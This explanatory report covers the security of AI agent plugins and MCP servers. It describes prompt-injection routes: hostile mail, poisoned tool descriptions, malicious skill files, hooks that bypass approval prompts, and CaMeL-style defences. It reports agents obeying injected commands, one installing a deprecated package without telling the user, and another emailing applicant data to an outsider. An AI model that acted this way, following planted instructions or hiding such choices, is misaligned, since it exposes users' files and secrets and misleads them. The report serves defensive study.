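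The cause was `uvx`, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The server's developers had written a lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of every dependency, but `uvx` didn't use it. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions PyPI offered that day that met the package's looser requirements. One server started 162 times in a week, usually from a cached copy, but the cache still held 19 builds of the same release.

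A hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it, so a machine that rebuilds every couple of days is more likely to download one than a machine that rebuilds twice a year. In June 2026, a worm spread through packages on PyPI with MCP-related names and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants. The servers on Corelight's workstation were valuable targets because they connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

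Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every start, at every installation or whenever someone built a new image. Lagermann said that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server with this problem, though he did not say how many that was. He reported the problem to the maintainers of the 23 servers. One company changed its security review as a result, and another began to repackage its server.

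Corelight tested a remedy by freezing five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with digests, started it directly without the launcher and switched off update checks. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and the installed packages always matched those from the first day. The test was small and the result unsurprising, but it shows that an operator can freeze a server with ordinary tools, although the frozen code could still have been malicious from the start.

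### The cost of ageing code

Frozen code doesn't receive security fixes automatically. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, including some that affected security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. A server with loose dependencies could have received the MCP SDK's fix for DNS rebinding at its next rebuild, while a frozen one had to wait until somebody updated its lock file.

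Operators therefore have to pin a server's version and also update it regularly. Lagermann's team checks its own servers for known vulnerabilities every night and releases an update the next morning if it finds any. A small company without such a team might update once a week and avoid releases that are only a few days old, because others often discover hijacked packages quickly. This also delays fixes by a few days.

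Some old code is abandoned and never gets fixed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a study by Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow. The researchers read transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent seems to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. The sample contained only sessions with abandoned servers, so it doesn't show how often agents choose one.

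Several of the packages were early reference servers from Anthropic, in a repository archived in May 2025. Glow's researchers found four serious vulnerabilities in them. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a browser. Hostile text that reached the model could make the server start any program on the machine, although the user had approved only web browsing. The maintainers won't fix this vulnerability in the archived repository, and the researchers had seen no attack that used it.

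The version number and publisher were correct in these cases. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find none, because the developers made honest mistakes. Warnings didn't always help either. In one session the agent learned that a package's owners had deprecated it, but installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. The abandoned packages had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm after July 2025. npm doesn't let their owners remove them because many people still use them.

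A check that runs just before the agent installs anything could stop this. Many agents already support such hooks, and a company could use one to refuse packages that their owners have deprecated. The hook would need an up-to-date list of deprecated packages, and it would cover only the agents the company had set it up on.

### How much can a user trust a Claude Code plugin?

Claude Code shows how these controls combine, and outsiders have found its documentation of them hard to follow. In August 2026, Red Hat described Claude Code's marketplace as running on implicit trust, with no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandbox. Installing a plugin gives its code full access to the user's terminal, files and environment variables. A plugin can include a hook that runs a command at the start of every session, before the user types anything.

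A marketplace can pin a Claude Code plugin to a reviewed commit, a feature AIR documented in May. Plugin4Shell was a bypass of this pinning, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.179. Red Hat's later claim that Claude Code offers no version pinning or content hash is too broad, but its warning that a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's main branch still applies when the marketplace names no commit.

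The marketplace's maintainers also control the pin. When they list a newer commit, Claude Code's background updates can install it without asking the user. Pinning therefore does little for a careful user if the maintainers are careless. Red Hat recommends that plugin authors publish fixed releases and direct users to them, which at least lets users choose a particular version.

The claim about the sandbox needs a smaller correction, since Claude Code has an optional sandbox that is off by default. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's review from August 2026, also notes that plugin hooks can approve commands without the user noticing. In a PromptArmor demonstration cited by Red Hat, a malicious hook got past the approval prompt, and hidden instructions then led Claude Code to send the user's files to an attacker. A user who relies on these prompts to supervise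 a plugin should check its hooks first.

A plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace can still be insecure. Researchers at Pluto Security examined one called Hookify, which reads rules from the user's project folder and passes them to the model through a trusted channel. Anyone who could add a file to the project could therefore give the model instructions. In the researchers' tests, such instructions led the model to reveal local secrets.

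Anthropic closed the report because it considered the behaviour intended. When a user opens a folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it, and Anthropic treats instructions in a trusted folder as trusted too. OpenClaw's maintainers apply similar reasoning when a user installs a plugin. But a developer who trusts a folder to read a colleague's code may not realise that an installed plugin will treat files in it as instructions. Signing or pinning Hookify would not have prevented this, because the plugin's own code had not changed.

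## What can an SDK do when a plugin misleads the model?

Hookify could do harm through the text it gave the model, as could the weather plugin whose forecast contained a hostile instruction. No sandbox around the plugin prevents this kind of harm. A plugin can supply such text in a tool's description, a skill's instructions or a tool's result.

### An honest mail plugin and a separate file tool

Suppose a user has a mail plugin that can read and send messages. It runs in a sandbox, holds only the mail account's token and can contact only the mail server. A separate file tool can read the user's documents folder but has no network access. The user asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send last year's tax return to an outside address.

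| Step | Checks that pass |
|---|---|
| The model asks the mail plugin for new messages | The plugin has permission to read mail |
| The plugin fetches and returns the messages | It contacted only the mail server, and the result has the agreed form |
| The core adds the messages to the model's input | None applies, since the model needs the text to summarise it |
| The model asks the file tool for the tax return | The file is in the documents folder |
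| The model asks the mail plugin to send the file to the stranger | The plugin has permission to send mail, and the address is valid |

Neither plugin exceeded its permissions. The mail plugin never opened a file on the computer, and the file tool never used the network. Let *G*<sub>mail</sub> and *G*<sub>file</sub> be the access that the core offers each plugin, as in the containment test. The model can use everything in *G*<sub>mail</sub> ∪ *G*<sub>file</sub> and carry data from one plugin to the other. A stranger who controls part of the model's input therefore gets a route from the documents folder to the internet, which neither plugin has on its own.

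Each check in the table concerns one plugin and one action. None takes into account that the user only wanted a summary, or that a stranger supplied the address.

### Hostile tool descriptions

A hostile plugin author can influence the model before it calls any tool by hiding instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads while deciding what to do. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for attacks through MCP servers, calls this "tool poisoning".

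*MCPXKIT* (2025) tested attacks of this kind, running each case 10 times. In one, a tool's description changed how the model used other, harmless tools. In another, the description claimed that the tool was the best available, to get the model to choose it. Both succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. But *MCPXKIT* counted an attack as successful if the agent either used the malicious tool or produced the intended result, so the second attack shows that a boastful description can get a tool chosen, not that the tool then does harm. With only ten runs per case, the success rates are also rough.

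*MCPTox* reports that attacks written for tool results worked much less often when moved into tool descriptions. Attackers have to write differently for each route, so an agent that resists hostile emails in a test may still follow a hostile tool description.

Reviewers have trouble catching these attacks because the plugin's code can be harmless. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail skill whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. The honest version's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while the hostile version's tell it to copy a password from its input. The code and interface are identical, so a reviewer who checks only the code has to judge both versions the same way. The paper proves that such a reviewer can't safely exempt either version from runtime checks. Reading the instructions helps only if the reviewer notices what they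 would make the model do.

### How coding agents treat hostile skills

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how readily agents follow hostile skills in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers had begun to use coding agents. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks, and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding sentence about every command. Each of the resulting 2,826 skill files presented its command as a routine step that the agent had to run before any other work.

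The researchers put each file in a code repository and asked an agent to build a simple web app there. The request itself was harmless but told the agent to look at the available skills first. They tested Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source agent, with Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both agents ran without approval prompts and had 120 seconds for each task. Three small language models read the logs and voted on whether the agent had complied.

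| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Agent complied, by majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| After adding clear statements of intent that the vote missed | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Estimate using a human check of disputed runs | 95.5% | 70.9% |
| Complied with commands for sending data out | 95.5% | 38.5% |

"Complied" means the agent wrote that it would run the command or had run it. A separate check for execution confirmed it in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which they think stopped the agents before the commands finished. This explanation is incomplete, because they chose the 120-second limit after early runs showed it was long enough for an agent to run or decline the command. The percentages therefore measure how often the agents agreed to an attack, and we can't tell from the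 study how often an attack would have done damage.

The Qwen figure is also less certain than the Gemini one. One judge model classified 94.8 per cent of Qwen's runs as compliant and another 22.4 per cent, because Qwen often mentioned the step and then moved on without clearly committing to it. The human check supports the combined figure, although only one researcher did the labelling.

The agents rarely resisted out of caution. They explicitly recognised the attack in 1.99 per cent of all runs. In most of the other runs where they did not comply, they overlooked the step, or mentioned it and did something else.

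Yang and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound, since attackers could use better disguises than the single wording they tested. But some test conditions helped the attacker, including the instruction to consult the skills and the lack of approval prompts. The test also covered only two agents, which can't represent all agents. In the SkillGuard tests, Claude Code without added protection resisted nearly all of a different set of attacks.

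A skill's text calls no SDK function, so the SDK cannot check it. The core receives only the shell command that the model requests. An operating-system sandbox can still limit that command, but Codex applies its sandbox to a whole session. Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* therefore recommends running trusted and untrusted plugins in separate sessions.

### What an interface can contribute

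The core can use information from the SDK to limit what the model does after reading a hostile message, but an SDK can't make the model recognise that the message is hostile.

| Measure | Effect in the mail example | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed results | Separate the sender and date from the message, whose text can still contain an instruction | The core, using a form the author declares |
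| Labels of origin | Record that a stranger wrote the text | The core, if it acts on the label |
| Tool allowlist | Withholds the file tool and the sending function during a summary | The core |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Shows the user the stranger's address before the file leaves | The core, if it knows that sending is irreversible |
| Separate credentials for each agent | Give the agent that reads mail a token that can't send | The mail service |

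If the user only wants to know how many messages arrived, a typed result can be a single number, so the model never sees the hostile text. But the model has to read the text to summarize the messages.

A core can use a label of origin in two ways. The first, called spotlighting, is to mark the stranger's text in the model's input and tell the model not to follow instructions there. This depends on the model following that rule, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) classes it as a heuristic. The second, used by a system called FIDES, is to keep the labels outside the model and check them before each tool call, so the check still applies when the text misleads the model.

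The allowlist and the read-only token would both stop the attack. The token is stronger because the mail service would refuse to send the message even if the core had a bug. But both work only because the agent can write a summary without sending anything. If the user asks the agent to reply to a message and attach a document, the agent needs the same tools that the attacker wants to use.

OpenAI's guide for plugin developers leaves much of this work to them. It tells them to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to check every input there, even input from the model. They should request only the permissions they need, verify them on every call and return only the data that the current request requires. The host provides confirmation prompts and confines the plugin's widgets. Developers are responsible for using those prompts for destructive actions, so this safeguard depends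 partly on whether they recognise which actions are destructive.

The guide also recommends reviewing tool descriptions and adding warnings against misuse, such as telling the model not to use a tool to delete records. These warnings are more text for the model to follow, and a hostile message can contradict them.

A plugin whose author followed everything in the guide could still send the tax return to the stranger. Its server receives a valid token, a valid address and a properly formatted attachment. The server can't determine whether the address came from the user or from a message, because the model passes it as an ordinary argument either way, and only the core could have tracked its source.

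### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL (2025), a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes the core track where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension. CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never a tool's results. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program needs, but it has no tools.

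The program for summarising the morning's mail has one call that reads the mail and one that passes it to the quarantined model. The stranger's instruction may distort the summary, but it can't add a call to the file tool, because the program is already written.

Some requests need more than a fixed plan. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the tax return to an accountant whose address is in her latest message. The program might look like this, in simplified form:

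```python
message = read_latest_mail(sender="accountant")
address = quarantined_model("Find her address", message)
document = read_file("tax-return.pdf")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The plan is what the user wanted, but an attacker who can forge a message from the accountant can choose the address. CaMeL therefore also attaches labels to every value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. If the program computes one value from another, the labels carry over. Before each tool call, an interpreter, the ordinary program that runs the plan, applies a policy to the arguments and their labels. For sending a document *d* to a recipient *r*, the operator might require that

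Sources(*r*) ⊆ *T* and *r* ∈ Readers(*d*),

where *T* is the set of trusted sources, such as the user's own request. Here the address came from a message, so the first condition fails and the interpreter refuses the call. It would refuse a genuine address from the accountant too, and the user would have to type the address into the request.

### Results and cost

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Against CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the same models without a defence.

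How much CaMeL reduces task completion varies greatly with the model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites the main result of the original evaluation as 77 per cent of tasks completed with CaMeL and 84 per cent without. Across that evaluation's six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. Xu and colleagues' small models completed only 24.9 per cent of tasks with CaMeL, down from 59.4 per cent without it, because they often failed to write a program that ran.

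A program that runs can still do the wrong thing, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing results. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 harmless tasks, and it completed 49. In at least 22 of the others, the program ran but didn't do what the user had asked. In at least 17, the policies blocked the program even though there was no attack.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests saving known-safe plans for common requests so the privileged model doesn't have to write them again.

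### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL's policies work best with tools whose arguments have a clear meaning. The `to` argument of a mail tool always contains a recipient, so an operator can write a rule about it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They found no practical way to write such policies, because a click at the same coordinates might close a window or delete a file. Their version kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

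The same problem may explain why *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable security gain from a simplified, CaMeL-style check on the shell commands an agent runs. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, which omitted CaMeL's separate models and interpreter.

Foerster and colleagues also describe "branch steering". If the plan says to click one button when a cookie notice appears and another when it doesn't, an attacker can fake the notice and so choose which button the agent clicks, even though the agent follows its plan. Labels can miss this kind of influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL doesn't label a value when untrusted data caused the program to skip an assignment, although the skipped step reveals something about that data.

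A more basic limit is that CaMeL's privileged model treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a hostile description can shape the plan before the interpreter checks anything. A hostile skill can change the plan in the same way if the privileged model reads its instructions, but if only the quarantined model reads a skill's instructions, the agent can't follow them. The policies might still refuse a call that results from a changed plan, but only if they cover that call.

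PACE checks each call just before it runs. The core works out from the user's request which effects the agent may cause, and a skill's text can't extend that list. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest or joint-lowest rate of successful attacks in 76 of 79 comparisons, and it reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. But the tested version could restore a call after blocking it, and the proofs apply to a stricter version.

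### Newer designs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that passed work to one another, all using CaMeL without additional policies. The first fetched data about job applicants from a database, the second summarised it, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction, which the second agent included in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider.

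Even when agents have separate credentials, one that can only read mail may still get another to send it. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this with multi-CaMeL, which gives each request between agents separate channels for instructions and data. The data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output.

Averaged over five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL alone, and none with multi-CaMeL. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers don't take this as proof of immunity because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest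 models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

CapLite is Xu and colleagues' own design. Before reading any results, the model lists the actions that will change something, instead of writing a program. Ordinary code then blocks additions to the list and requires every recipient, amount or destination to appear in the user's request. None of the same 13,935 attack attempts succeeded. Under attack, agents completed 29.0 per cent of tasks with CapLite, 27.2 per cent with CaMeL and 50.2 per cent with no defence. CapLite used about 17,100 tokens per task, while CaMeL used 93,700. But CapLite doesn't control free text, so a hostile message could still affect what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient.

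### What SDKs would have to change

Most of CaMeL belongs in the core, so a new SDK alone would not be enough. A core that sends every result back to the model that chooses the next action would need a separate planner and an interpreter. The SDK's part would be to supply the facts that the interpreter needs. An invented declaration for the mail plugin shows what these might be:

```ts
registerTool({
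  name: "read_mail",
  effect: "read",
  returns: {
    folder: { type: "string", writtenBy: "user" },
    sender: { type: "string", writtenBy: "outsider" },
    body:   { type: "string", writtenBy: "outsider" },
  },
});

registerTool({
  name: "send_mail",
  effect: "irreversible",
  targetArguments: ["to"],
});
```

The planner needs `returns` because it writes code that handles a result before seeing one. The tools in the benchmarks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used lacked this information, so the researchers had to write it for every tool, which they consider a modest, one-time job. Each field has its own label because a single result can mix the user's words with a stranger's.

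The `effect` and `targetArguments` fields would replace guesses with declarations by the plugin's author. CapLite decides whether a tool only reads by looking at the verbs in its name and documentation, such as "get" or "send", and refuses tools with unfamiliar verbs. An explicit field would let more tools work. But a hostile author could declare a deleting tool as "read", so the core should treat all plugin output as untrusted by default, and accept a plugin's claim that its output can be trusted only if somebody has reviewed the plugin.

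The labels also have to stay attached to the data whatever happens to it. OpenClaw lets some plugins rewrite a tool's result before the model sees it, and a rewritten message would have to keep its original label. If the mail plugin saves a message as a file, the file tool must not present the text as the user's own. Native plugins would have to run outside the core's process, because inside it they could edit the labels directly.

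Somebody also has to write the policies, which is easy to get wrong. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn companies' written rules into automatic checks. The model turned a rule about authenticating customers first into a ban on every tool, including the two that look customers up to authenticate them. The researchers' automatic tests repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 per cent for a shop. A plugin author could supply a sensible default policy for each tool, but the operator would have to decide which sources to trust.

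Finally, the core would need a rule for the text that the planner reads. It could accept descriptions and skills only from plugins that the user has installed, in the exact version that somebody reviewed. A skill file that the agent finds in a repository, as in Yang and colleagues' test, would count as data, so the agent could summarise it for the user but could not follow it.
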